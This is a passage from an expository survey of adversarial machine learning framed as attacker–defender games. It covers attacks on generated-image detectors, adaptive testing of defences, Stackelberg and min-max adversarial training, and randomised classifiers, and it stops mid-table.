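Accuracy can understate the damage an attack does. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), a one-step attack with ε = 0.01 reduced a detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%, which is close to chance. The published precision and recall imply that the detector still accepted 83% of the real photographs but caught only about 7% of the generated images.

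Some detectors of generated images don't use a trained classifier. They pass the image through the part of a generator that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. In theory, a generator rebuilds its own images more accurately than real photographs, so a small rebuilding error counts as evidence that the image is generated. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, use gradients to increase that error. In a small test with 300 generated and 100 real images, changes of 3 or 4 levels out of 255 generally reduced the performance of three such detectors to chance or below. Mild compression afterwards weakened the attack only slightly. The attacker often has full information, because the developers of many generators have published the part that the detector relies on.

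### Attacking the whole defended system

A defended system may clean up the image before classifying it, choose among several networks at random or refuse suspicious inputs. The attacker's best response depends on all of this, so a fair test, which researchers call adaptive, has to attack everything between the submitted image and the final verdict. Attacking only the network inside the system is a best response to a classifier that the defender does not use, the same mistake the spammer makes in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

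Defensive distillation shows that a test can mislead when the attack does not suit the defence. The defender trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second. Throughout training, the defender divides the scores by 100 before the softmax, so the second network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. The defender leaves out the division when the network is in use, and the softmax then gives the top class a probability of almost exactly one. The gradient of that probability is so small that it rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no direction in which to change the image. In the original tests, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

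Carlini and Wagner took the gradient of the scores instead of the shares, and their attack succeeded on every image. For random targets on MNIST, the average distance was 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an undefended network. Apart from this slight increase, the defence only made counterfeits harder to find. Correcting the rounding by dividing the scores by 100 again did not make every older attack work. The one-step method still failed, and they could not explain why.

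A few checks can reveal that a defence was tested with too weak an attack. Madry and colleagues mention a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have done so well, and the attack must have missed counterfeits that were easy to find. An attack with many steps should also lower accuracy at least as much as one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the parameters should lower it at least as much as one who doesn't. Madry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network passes this last check, with an accuracy of 50.0% under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself and 64.2% under the same attack computed on an independently trained copy.

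Adaptive tests take work because someone has to design an attack for each defence. As a quick first check, Eddoubi and colleagues offer 216,000 ready-made altered images, computed against their seven detectors together. The main set reduced the AUC of nine other detectors by between 13% and 81%, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255. A detector that fails on these images is not robust, but they stress that a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

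One of the three detectors in the work by Demchenko and colleagues still needs to be tested against such an attack. This detector can use a second score, which measures how well the generator removes noise from the image's compressed form. On 100 generated images, the score became more useful as the attack grew stronger, because the alterations pushed the images away from what the generator normally produces. Adding it made the detector considerably harder to fool with one of their two attacks and slightly harder with the other. But both attacks targeted only the rebuilding error. An attacker who knew about the second score would add a term for it to the objective, and the detector's accuracy against that attacker is unknown.

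## Choosing the classifier with the attacker's reply in mind

A defender who can predict how an attacker will alter an image can account for the alteration when choosing the classifier. In ordinary training, the defender chooses parameters that minimize average error on unaltered images. In a Stackelberg game where the defender moves first, the error to minimize is the average after the attacker's best response. This problem is much harder because the best response changes whenever the parameters change.

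### A problem inside a problem

Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters and A for an attack, meaning a rule that turns each input into an altered one. L_D(θ, A) is the defender's loss. L_A(θ, A) is the attacker's loss, which includes the cost of making the changes. The defender's problem is

choose θ to minimise L_D(θ, A*), where A* is the attack that minimises L_A(θ, A)

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. To evaluate a single choice of θ, the defender has to solve the attacker's whole problem. Brückner and Scheffer point out that such problems are NP-hard even when every loss and constraint is linear. When several attacks suit the attacker equally well but harm the defender to different degrees, Brückner and Scheffer assume that the attacker picks the most harmful one. Bilevel models that make this assumption are called "pessimistic".

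In a zero-sum game, L_A is simply −L_D, so the attacker's best response is the attack that maximises the defender's loss. Both levels then share one function:

min over θ, max over A, of L_D(θ, A)

For images, the defender's loss is usually the network's average error J, and the attacker may add any change δ within the perturbation budget ε. Since the attacker can choose the worst δ for each image separately, the problem becomes

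min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, the defender tries to solve this problem by alternating between two steps. The defender first uses a gradient attack to search for the worst δ for each image in a batch, then adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to reduce the error on the altered images.

The zero-sum assumption can lead a defender to choose a worse classifier. Suppose a bank has to choose between two face recognisers, P and Q, and an attacker can use counterfeit faces either to steal from accounts or to sabotage them.

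| | Theft: attacker gains / bank loses | Sabotage: attacker gains / bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser P | 2 / 2 | 1 / 9 |
| Recogniser Q | 4 / 4 | 1 / 5 |

If the bank assumes that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, it expects to lose 9 with P and 5 with Q, so it installs Q. But this attacker gains more from theft under either recogniser. The bank therefore loses 4 with Q, the min-max solution, and would have lost only 2 with P, the bilevel solution. In return, Q limits the loss to 5 whatever the attacker wants, while the bank can lose 9 with P if it has misjudged the attacker's motives.

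### Spam filters that anticipate the disguise

The second filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004 was an early attempt to include the attacker's reply in the classifier. To judge a message x′, it needs the total probability of all the spam messages that an attacker would disguise as x′. There are far too many candidates to test one by one, but an attacker who loses something with every change never makes an unnecessary one. The filter can therefore undo one possible change at a time and check whether the plain filter would then have blocked the message. If not, no attacker would have made that change. Dalvi and colleagues prove that adding up the probabilities of only the messages one necessary change away from x′ gives a lower bound on the total. In their experiments this bound was good enough, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

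The same reasoning reduced false alarms. In this model, spammers hardly ever send a message undisguised if an easy disguise exists, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate. But if the plain filter would block a message and an easy disguise exists, the formula gives the undisguised version a spam probability of zero, because a spammer would supposedly have disguised it. The second filter therefore doesn't solve the Stackelberg problem, since a spammer who knew about it could send the original message unchanged and get it through.

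Brückner and Scheffer do solve a version of that problem. Their simplest case shows how the inner optimisation can disappear. The filter computes a score w·x from a message's features x and blocks the message if the score is too high. The attacker wants a low score but pays for moving the message, so for each message they minimise

w·x′ + (ρ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖²

where ρ is the price of change. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − w/ρ. Every message moves by the same amount in the same direction, and its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. The defender can put this reply straight into the training problem and is left with an ordinary minimisation over w.

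The result also shows why large weights can be self-defeating. If the squared weights add up to 4 and ρ is 2, the attacker lowers each score by 2. Doubling all the weights doubles the original scores but quadruples the attacker's reduction to 8. The trained filter leaves a wider safety margin on the spam side of the threshold than on the legitimate side, because the attacker is expected to push spam across it. An existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, already did this without a game-theoretic reason.

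For other smooth, convex attacker losses, each message still moves along w, and one equation per message determines how far. Standard software can then find a local optimum. The theorem doesn't cover the zero-sum case, because the attacker's loss is then the negative of the defender's, and the negative of a convex loss isn't convex unless the loss is a straight line.

For the experiments, Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on samples of 400 old emails and tested them on later mail from four collections, each split into 20 successive periods. This gave 80 comparisons between any two methods:

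| The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss against | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| The zero-sum Stackelberg filter | 48 | 9 |
| The filter from the simultaneous-move game | 16 | 14 |

Giving the attacker separate aims made a clear difference, but the order of moves had almost no effect. The order may have mattered so little because the spammers who wrote the later emails had never seen any of these filters, so the test could not measure how well a filter does against someone who has studied it. The filters did adapt sensibly to spammers and legitimate senders. With the lowest penalty on changes, the model predicted about 15 added and 18 deleted words per spam message, but fewer than two of each per legitimate message, whose sender has little reason to evade the filter.

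If the model penalises changes too lightly, the defender prepares for attacks that nobody would carry out. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a spam message warning that the reader's account has been compromised. The paper compares texts by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the vectors representing two texts point the same way. A reworded warning had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of only 0.735 but a loss of 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would therefore choose the meaningless string, although no reader would click on it.

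Benfield and colleagues therefore allow only replies whose similarity to the original exceeds a threshold. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in a collection of emails and another of Amazon reviews, then tested on later years. On the emails, the loosest of the three thresholds they tried, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median results. The restricted model also depended much less than an unrestricted one on where the search started. Their comparison with other methods is less convincing, because it uses the settings that worked best in each test year, which a defender could not have known in advance.

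They did not test images, where the same problem arises. With a large enough perturbation budget, an attacker can turn a 7 into a real 1, and adversarial training would then teach the network to classify it as a 7. The budget in adversarial training serves the same purpose as the similarity threshold.

### Why retraining against the last attack fails

The most obvious defence is to collect the attacker's images, add them to the training set with their correct labels and retrain. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) tested what happens when the attacker keeps making new images against the retrained classifier and the defender keeps retraining. The MNIST budgets given here are half the published ones because the paper scales pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1.

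With a budget of 0.1, a one-step gradient attack raised an ordinary digit network's error rate from 2.6% to 93.3%. Retraining on an equal mixture of original and altered images reduced the error under that attack to 1.1%. But when the attacker computed new images from the retrained network, the error rose to 81.6%. The table shows the results of repeating this attack and retraining for 80 rounds. It also includes two networks trained against an attack that was updated throughout training.

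| Network | Round 1 attack | Round 2 attack | Round 80 attack | New attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| Retrained once | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| Retrained twice | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| Retrained 80 times | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |
| Attack updated throughout | 15.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Attack updated throughout, with penalty | 8.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |

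The second retraining protected the network against the second attack but removed almost all its protection against the first. This is the same cycle as in the game with classifiers A and B. After 80 rounds the network was fairly robust, but a new attack still fooled it five times as often as it fooled the two networks in the bottom rows. Those networks could not fit a fixed set of altered images, because the images changed with every small step of training.

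The penalty in the last row comes from asking how the loss changes when the defender changes θ. The error on the current altered images changes, and so do the images that the attacker will produce next. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂A/∂θ) · (∂L/∂A)

Simple alternation uses only the first term. Hamm and Mehra show that, for an attack that takes one step along the gradient, including the second term amounts to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared size of the gradient with respect to the pixels. Training then favours networks whose error changes slowly as the image changes, so an attacker gains less from each step.

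If the attacker always found the exact worst image within the budget, the second term would normally be zero, because a slight shift in the attack has almost no effect on the loss at a maximum. The penalty therefore compensates for an attack that stops short of the maximum, so a stronger attack in training should reduce the need for it. In the table, the penalty nearly halved the worst result, from 15.7% to 8.5%, although Hamm and Mehra describe the overall advantage as not large.

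### An attacker that learns

All the attacks in that table take a single gradient step. Hamm and Mehra also trained an attack network, which receives an image and its correct label and returns an altered image within the same budget. They trained it to raise the error of one particular classifier. Once trained, it can alter a new image in a single pass, without computing a gradient.

At a budget of 0.1, the network with the penalty misclassified at most 8.5% of images under any one-step attack in the table, but 95.6% of the images from an attack network trained against it. The network that had gone through 80 rounds of retraining misclassified all of them. With half the budget, the attack network still fooled the penalised network 49.8% of the time.

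The defences were solutions to a min-max problem in which the attacker could take only one step. The maximum loss over all changes within the budget was much higher than the maximum over one-step attacks. Training against a weak attack gives, at best, a guarantee against that attack.

Training against the attack network itself worked well on MNIST. At a budget of 0.1, the resulting classifier misclassified 1.0% of the attack network's images and 10.9% of those from a one-step attack absent from its training. At a budget of 0.2, it still misclassified 36.4% of the attack network's images, compared with 89.7% for a classifier trained by simple alternation.

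The results on CIFAR-10 were much less favourable. Classifiers trained against the attack network misread 73% to 78% of images after a one-step attack, only slightly better than the 77% to 82% for an undefended network. Updating the attack throughout training also didn't always beat repeated retraining. At the two larger of four budgets, a network retrained 40 times had error rates of 42.3% and 33.8% against a new one-step attack, compared with 48.7% and 46.2% for the penalised network. The penalised network had the lower error rate at all four budgets only when the comparison used whichever of the two kinds of attack caused more errors. By that measure, its error rate at the largest budget was 60.7%, compared with 79.7% for the retrained network.

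Hamm and Mehra suggest training each version of the classifier against the strongest of several kinds of attack, but left this for later because of the computation it needs. Madry and colleagues, working at the same time, instead trained against the many-step gradient attack, which comes closer to the true maximum without needing a separate network. Their method became the usual form of adversarial training.

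### When the attacker moves first

Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, also set a learned attacker against an image network, but in their game the attacker leads by altering the data and the network follows by retraining. The attacker doesn't know the network's parameters or how the defender trains it, and sees only the network's error rate, so the game falls outside the full-information case.

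The attacker uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code consists of means and variances, and the attacker adds a shift α to them before rebuilding. The attacker's payoff is

error on the chosen class − λ · size of α

so, as in the spam models, the attacker weighs success against the cost of change. A search that tries random steps of decreasing size looks for the best α. The network then retrains on the altered images, and the search begins again.

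The attacker tried to make networks misread seven of the digits as an 8, and photographs of eight celebrities as Jackie Chan. The error measure is 100% minus the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. On MNIST, the altered images raised this error from 1–5% to 9–55%, depending on the digit, and a final round of retraining reduced it to 4–6%. For the faces, the error rose from 2–24% to 28–44%, and retraining reduced it to 10–27%.

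These figures are weak evidence of how secure the retrained networks are. Chivukula and colleagues trained them on images altered by the final shifts and tested them on other images altered the same way. Hamm and Mehra's retrained network did equally well in the corresponding test, with an error of 1.1%, and then failed when the attacker made a new move. Chivukula and colleagues call the end point of their game a Nash equilibrium, but their published algorithm stops once the attacker's payoff has risen and the network's error has passed a preset threshold. Those conditions can be met even if one of the players could still do better.

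It is also unclear whether the altered images still belong to their original classes. The search measures its steps as fractions of the difference between the average codes of the two classes, so a large enough shift would turn a 3 into a real 8. The payoff discourages large shifts, but the paper reports no human judgements of which digit or face the altered images show.

### Does a best network exist?

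Most proofs that such games have an equilibrium, including the one by Bose and colleagues, require the defender's set of choices to be convex, and the set of networks with a fixed architecture isn't. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) avoid this problem in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* by letting the defender move first.

The proof that an equilibrium exists requires only that each parameter stay within fixed limits and that the loss change continuously with the parameters and the image. For every network, some change within the attacker's budget then maximises the loss, and this maximum loss varies continuously with the parameters. Because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum, some network minimises the maximum loss. That network, together with the attacker's best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium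 and the exact solution of the adversarial training problem.

The existence of a Stackelberg equilibrium guarantees the defender very little. The game with classifiers A and B also has one when the defender must permanently install either A or B, but the attacker wins every time.

Gao and colleagues go further and state that, if the loss is the margin loss, the equilibrium network has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it is negative when the network is right. Their proof assumes that a network with the lowest average margin loss also has the lowest error rate, which doesn't follow.

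A classifier for one-pixel images shows why. It computes s = w·x + b, where x is the pixel's brightness and w and b must lie between −1 and 1, and answers "day" if s is positive and "night" if s is negative. Two thirds of the images show day and have a brightness of 0.8, and the rest show night and have a brightness of 0.2. The attacker can change the brightness by 0.1. The margin loss is −s for a day image and s for a night image.

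| Parameters | Average margin loss under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, b = −0.5 | −0.2 | 100% |
| w = 1, b = 1 | −0.7 | 67% |

The parameters in the second row give the lowest possible margin loss, yet the classifier labels every image "day", because its large margin on the common class outweighs its errors on the rare one. The existence proof still holds. For any finite set of images, some network of a given structure has the highest robust accuracy, because robust accuracy can take only finitely many values. But minimising the average margin loss doesn't always find that network.

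The theory also gives no practical method for finding even the network with the lowest loss. Training a deep network can stop at parameters that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, and the attack used in training may miss the worst image. Gao and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with the margin loss and a budget of 8 levels out of 255, reaching robust accuracies of 29.0% and 40.1%. They describe these values as maximal, but the experiment does not show that training found the best parameters.

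A more informative experiment followed, in which ordinary training continued but the parameters could change by no more than 3%. In the better network, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while robust accuracy stayed at 40.1%. The measurements used 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so the gain on new images may differ. Still, adversarial training had evidently left the defender room to improve ordinary accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

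Beyond that point the two aims can conflict. Let R be the loss under the worst attack and N the loss on unaltered images. Pure adversarial training minimises R alone. Gao and colleagues show that minimising R + λN instead never raises N or lowers R. The break-even calculation of Samsinger and colleagues suggests how to choose λ. If a share ρ of images comes from an attacker, the average loss is ρR + (1 − ρ)N, so λ should be (1 − ρ)/ρ. This is zero, as in pure adversarial training, only if every image comes from an attacker. If attackers send 1% of the images, N should get 99 times as much weight as R.

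### When the training loss is not the error

A defender wants a low error rate, but training minimises a smooth substitute, usually J = −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In the 2023 paper *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey and colleagues object to using this substitute as the objective for both the attacker and the defender.

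For the defender, J is a safe substitute for the error rate. If the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a share of at most one half, so J for that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average J far below 0.69 over a set of images therefore guarantees a low error rate on them.

The attacker has no such guarantee. Suppose that the budget allows two ways to alter a handwritten 7:

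| Alteration | Share for "7" | Highest rival share | J | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the doubt over all digits | 0.11 | 0.099 | 2.21 | 7 |
| Raise a single rival | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises J chooses the first alteration, and the network still classifies the image as "7", although the second alteration would have fooled it. A network adversarially trained on the first kind of image can achieve a low error rate on its training attacks and still be vulnerable to other attacks within the same budget. Finding the exact maximum of J wouldn't help, because the alteration that maximises J may not fool the network even when another would.

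Robey and colleagues propose a different function for each player. The attacker maximises the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one. This margin is positive exactly when the label is wrong, so an attacker who maximises it will find a counterfeit if the budget allows one. In practice, the attacker targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the most successful result. The defender then minimises J on the images the attacker finds. The two players still want opposite labels, but their losses no longer add up to zero, so the problem is bilevel again.

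The day-and-night example fits this division. The margin is a good guide for an attacker working on one image, but a poor one for a defender who averages it over many images. J is a good guide for the defender but a poor one for the attacker.

In experiments, networks trained this way were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which continued training improves a network's robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. The new attack matched the best existing attacks and sometimes beat them. Attacking towards every wrong class would take a lot of computation for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

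### How robust the best networks are

Since researchers first applied the min-max formulation to deep networks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels out of 255 has risen from 45.8% for Madry and colleagues' 2017 network to 75.3% for the best network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. That network still misclassifies about a quarter of images when the attacker has full information, including those it gets wrong without any attack.

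Some errors may be unavoidable. If two images from different classes are close enough for the attacker to turn both into the same third image, every classifier without randomness gets at least one of them wrong. When the attacker can change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, this happens if no pixel differs between the two images by more than twice that limit, a difference of 16 levels in the CIFAR-10 tests. Three images from three different classes can all be this close to one another, and a single classifier can then protect only one of them. Counting such conflicts gives a lower bound on the error rate for every network.

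The limit is zero if the classes are far enough apart, and Gao and colleagues cite a proof that a perfectly robust classifier then exists. The similar 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST differ by the full range from black to white in at least one pixel, so an attacker with the usual budget of 0.3 can't turn them into the same image. A defender can check for pairs that are too close by measuring the distances between labelled images, without training a network. Even if there are none, the defender still has the harder task of finding a network that is robust on images nobody has labelled yet.

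## Randomising the classifier

A randomised classifier extends the coin toss between classifiers A and B to any number of networks, each chosen with its own probability. As before, the attacker knows everything except the result of each draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) adds that the draw must be independent of the image. If a program derived the draw from the pixels, an attacker could work out the result in advance.

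### A counterfeit that fools both classifiers

In the game with classifiers A and B, choosing between them at random with equal probability halves the attacker's success, because *a* fools only A and *b* fools only B. Suppose the attacker also has a counterfeit *c* that fools both but is worth only 0.6, perhaps because it opens an account with a lower credit limit.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
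| Defender uses A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defender uses B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Against a single known classifier, the attacker still gains 1. Against an even mix, *a* and *b* each give the attacker 0.5 on average and *c* gives 0.6, so the attacker submits *c*. The even mix therefore lowers the attacker's payoff from 1 to 0.6. No other mix lowers it further, because *c* gives 0.6 whichever classifier the defender draws. Mixing would not help the defender if *c* gave 1, and the attacker would not submit *c* against an even mix if it gave less than 0.5.

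The defender has to keep mixing even though the attacker never submits *a* or *b*, because the attacker would earn 1 again by submitting *a* if the defender went back to using A alone. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If the attacker has two attempts, with a fresh draw for each, and needs only one success, they can submit *a* first and then *c* if that fails, earning 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8 on average.

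The same reasoning applies to a set of images. Suppose that a single alteration can fool both networks on 40% of the images. On another 10%, the attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same alteration. Only A is vulnerable on a further 5%, and only B on another 5%. Each network alone then fails on 55% of the images. An even mix fails on all of the 40% and, on average, half of the other 20%, for a total of 50%. If B were much weaker than A, the images on which only B is vulnerable could outweigh this gain, and the defender would do better to use A alone.

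### Finding the best mix

When the lists of classifiers and attacks are short, a computer can find the best mix exactly. Let rᵢⱼ be the attacker's payoff from attack i against classifier j, and pⱼ the probability of using classifier j. The defender looks for the probabilities that allow the smallest v with

p₁rᵢ₁ + p₂rᵢ₂ + … ≤ v for every attack i

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. In the example above, the conditions are p ≤ v, 1 − p ≤ v and 0.6 ≤ v, where p is the probability of using A. The smallest possible v is 0.6, and any p between 0.4 and 0.6 achieves it. The defender does not always have this choice. In their game about when to use a defence, Samsinger and colleagues prove that if both sides play every move with positive probability in an equilibrium, that equilibrium is the only one.

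*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) fills the table with leading attacks and defences for counterfeit images, then solves it by linear programming. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. If an attacker invents a new one, it adds a condition to the linear program, as *c* did, and v may rise. The mixed equilibrium in the transparency study by Fenaux and colleagues also came from a small table of this kind.

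Meunier and colleagues instead allow every alteration within the perturbation budget. They prove that approximate equilibria always exist and that the order of moves doesn't matter once both sides may randomise. The lowest error rate a defender can guarantee while revealing the mix of classifiers equals the highest an attacker can force by choosing alterations at random without seeing the classifier. The theorem doesn't give the value of that error rate. They also note that if the classes are far enough apart, some single classifier does as well as any mix.

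A defender with a fixed set of L networks can use an iterative procedure to choose the probability of using each one. The procedure starts with equal probabilities, computes the attacker's best response to the mix, moves probability away from the networks that this response fools most often, and repeats. If every best response is exact, the best mix found in T rounds has an error rate at most 2√(L/T) above the optimum on the images used in the calculation. With four networks, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points requires 6,400 rounds. But computing an exact best response is usually NP-hard, so in practice the defender has to rely on an attack that may miss the worst alteration.

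### Random thresholds

Even a defender with only one way of ranking inputs can benefit from randomness, by varying the threshold for raising an alarm. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work this out for a game in which false alarms have a cost. Each input comes from an attacker with probability p and otherwise from an ordinary user. An attacker who submits input v gains R(v), and loses c_d if the defender flags it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus

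((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · false alarm rate

where c_fa is the cost of one false alarm and the division by p expresses the total per attack.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender, who could flag any set of inputs, only needs to consider rules that flag every input whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. They also prove that the defender should usually draw this threshold at random. The defender sets the probabilities so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one input over another. If one input is worth Δ more to the attacker than the next best, the probability of flagging it must be higher by Δ/c_d, where c_d is the attacker's loss from being flagged.

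The attacker responds by imitating ordinary users, but only in the inputs with the highest rewards. For most of those inputs, the attacker's frequency is

((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · (frequency among ordinary users)

At this frequency, the defender gains exactly as much from catching attackers who send the input as it loses from false alarms on it.

In one numerical example, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and an attacker gains 1 from each access. Ordinary users access it about 20 times, following a binomial distribution. A fifth of users are attackers. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 from a false alarm. The formulas imply that the attacker always makes at least 23 accesses. Each access beyond 23 raises the probability of detection by 1/120, so an attacker who makes 100 accesses is detected 64% of the time and still gains 23 on average.

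The best fixed threshold would flag anyone with 32 or more accesses. The attacker would stop at 31, and false alarms would bring the defender's total loss to about 32.8 per attack. Randomising the threshold reduces this loss to about 25.5. The random threshold's range can start at a much lower number of accesses because it rarely flags users near that number, and so disturbs few ordinary users.

This attacker keeps the reward even when caught, just as a publisher of fake news may keep the advertising money. Dritsoula and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. It also fails for a face recogniser that keeps a door shut. None of the examples involves images.

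### Random weights and random shifts

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the simultaneous-move game of Brückner and colleagues by letting each player choose a probability distribution. The defender draws each weight of a linear classifier from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the attacker draws altered inputs in a similar way. The players' aims need not be exactly opposed. The tests included images.

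An equilibrium exists if both players' expected costs are continuous and each player's cost is quasi-convex in that player's own choice, which roughly means that it has a single valley. Guaranteeing a single equilibrium takes stronger conditions, which Rota Bulò and colleagues warn against enforcing. The defender could enforce them by raising the model's penalty on the attacker's changes, but would then be training against an attacker who makes smaller changes than a real one would.

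The experiments used two pairs of MNIST digits, 1 against 3 and 6 against 7, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. Without an attack, all the classifiers caught almost every digit of the class they were supposed to detect. Under attack, the randomised method did about as well on the first pair as the deterministic classifier from the older simultaneous-move game. On the second pair it matched a deterministic classifier trained against worst-case changes to the features. Against the more robust classifiers, the altered digits began to resemble the digits they were meant to pass for, so some may no longer have been counterfeits.

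On spam and on PDF files containing malicious code, the randomised method clearly outperformed the classifier from the older game. Rota Bulò and colleagues explain the result on spam by the method's more even weights, which force the attacker to change more features. A defender could get that benefit without hiding anything from the attacker. In these tests, the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and the formula for the attack uses the classifier's actual weights. The paper leaves open how much the probability distributions contribute.

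Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, randomise the image instead of the classifier. The attacker and the defender each add a change of Euclidean length at most ε, and a fixed two-class network labels the result. The attacker can choose a different change for each image, but the defender must apply the same shift v to all images or draw it from one distribution. The analysis assumes that the network is linear around each image out to a distance of 2ε. If f(x) is the network's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, the score after both changes is

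f(x) + ∇f(x) · (attacker's change) + ∇f(x) · v

The attacker's and defender's changes affect the score separately, so the attacker's best move doesn't depend on the defender's. That move, known as the fast gradient method, is always a step of length ε straight towards the boundary. For example, if an image's score is 3, the score's gradient has length 2 and ε is 2, the attack lowers the score by 4, to −1. A defender's shift of more than 0.5 in the direction of the gradient raises the score above zero again and so preserves the label.

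The defender's best response is a shift that protects as many images as possible. Pal and Vidal have the defender choose at random among all such shifts, and prove that this strategy and the fast gradient method form a Nash equilibrium. They call the defence randomised smoothing, a name that usually refers to adding random noise equally in all directions. They also show that always using one of the best shifts works just as well. The attacker would make the same move whichever of these shifts the defender chose, so the defender gains nothing by hiding its choice.

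Across all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, the defence raised average accuracy under the fast gradient method from 53.3% to 71.2%. Those figures come from the linear approximation. For one pair, 0 against 1, the paper also gives the accuracy of the actual network:

| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 63.0% | 95.6% |
| Many gradient steps | 47.7% | 75.1% |

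In the linear model, no attack beats the fast gradient method, but against the actual network a multi-step attack did much more damage, with or without the defence. The test also computed those steps without accounting for the defender's shift. An attacker who knew the shift could include it in every gradient, so the 75.1% figure may be too high.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected to its assumptions. One noted that for the undefended network under a many-step attack, the approximate and true accuracies were 37.9 percentage points apart. Pal and Vidal argue that linearity fails only near the places where flat pieces of the boundary meet, which together have no volume. Another reviewer replied that the region close to those places could still fill much of the space of images. The reviewers also questioned why the defender must treat all images alike, since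 many filters adapt to the image. One reviewer defended the model as a decent first step.

### Two networks built to disagree

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger argument for mixing, in which any single classifier is paired with a second one. The attacker is assumed to gain 1 from each error and lose λ, between 0 and 1, for each image altered. Against a known classifier h₁, the attacker's best response is to alter only the images close enough to h₁'s boundary to cross it. The defender then chooses h₂ as the best response to that attack, so h₂ correctly labels the images that have just crossed. By construction, an alteration that works against one classifier does not work against the other.

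The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. Pinot and colleagues prove that if α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ, the mix does strictly better than h₁ alone, even after the attacker adapts to it. The condition α > 1 − λ stops h₂ from creating new opportunities for the attacker, because an image altered to fool only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ for altering it. Images altered to fool h₁ sometimes fail because the defender classifies them with h₂.

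They illustrate this with a drawing in which the attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. An even mix of the ordinary classifier and its partner leaves two attacks that always work, halves the success rate of the other six, and creates three new ones that work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 6.5.

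The theorem covers only a narrow range of mixes when the attacker's penalty for altering an image is small. If the penalty is 5% of the gain from an error, the theorem covers only mixes that use h₂ less than 5% of the time. If there is no penalty, it covers none. Meunier and colleagues' proof also applies when there is no penalty, but it guarantees only that a best mix exists or that the defender can come arbitrarily close to one. That mix may be no better than a single classifier.

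In their experiments, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as h₁. They altered the training images to fool h₁ and trained h₂ on the altered images in the ordinary way. The mix used h₁ 80% of the time and h₂ the other 20%. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 without penalty, and took 100 gradient steps.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10: unaltered / attacked | CIFAR-100: unaltered / attacked |
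|---|---|---|
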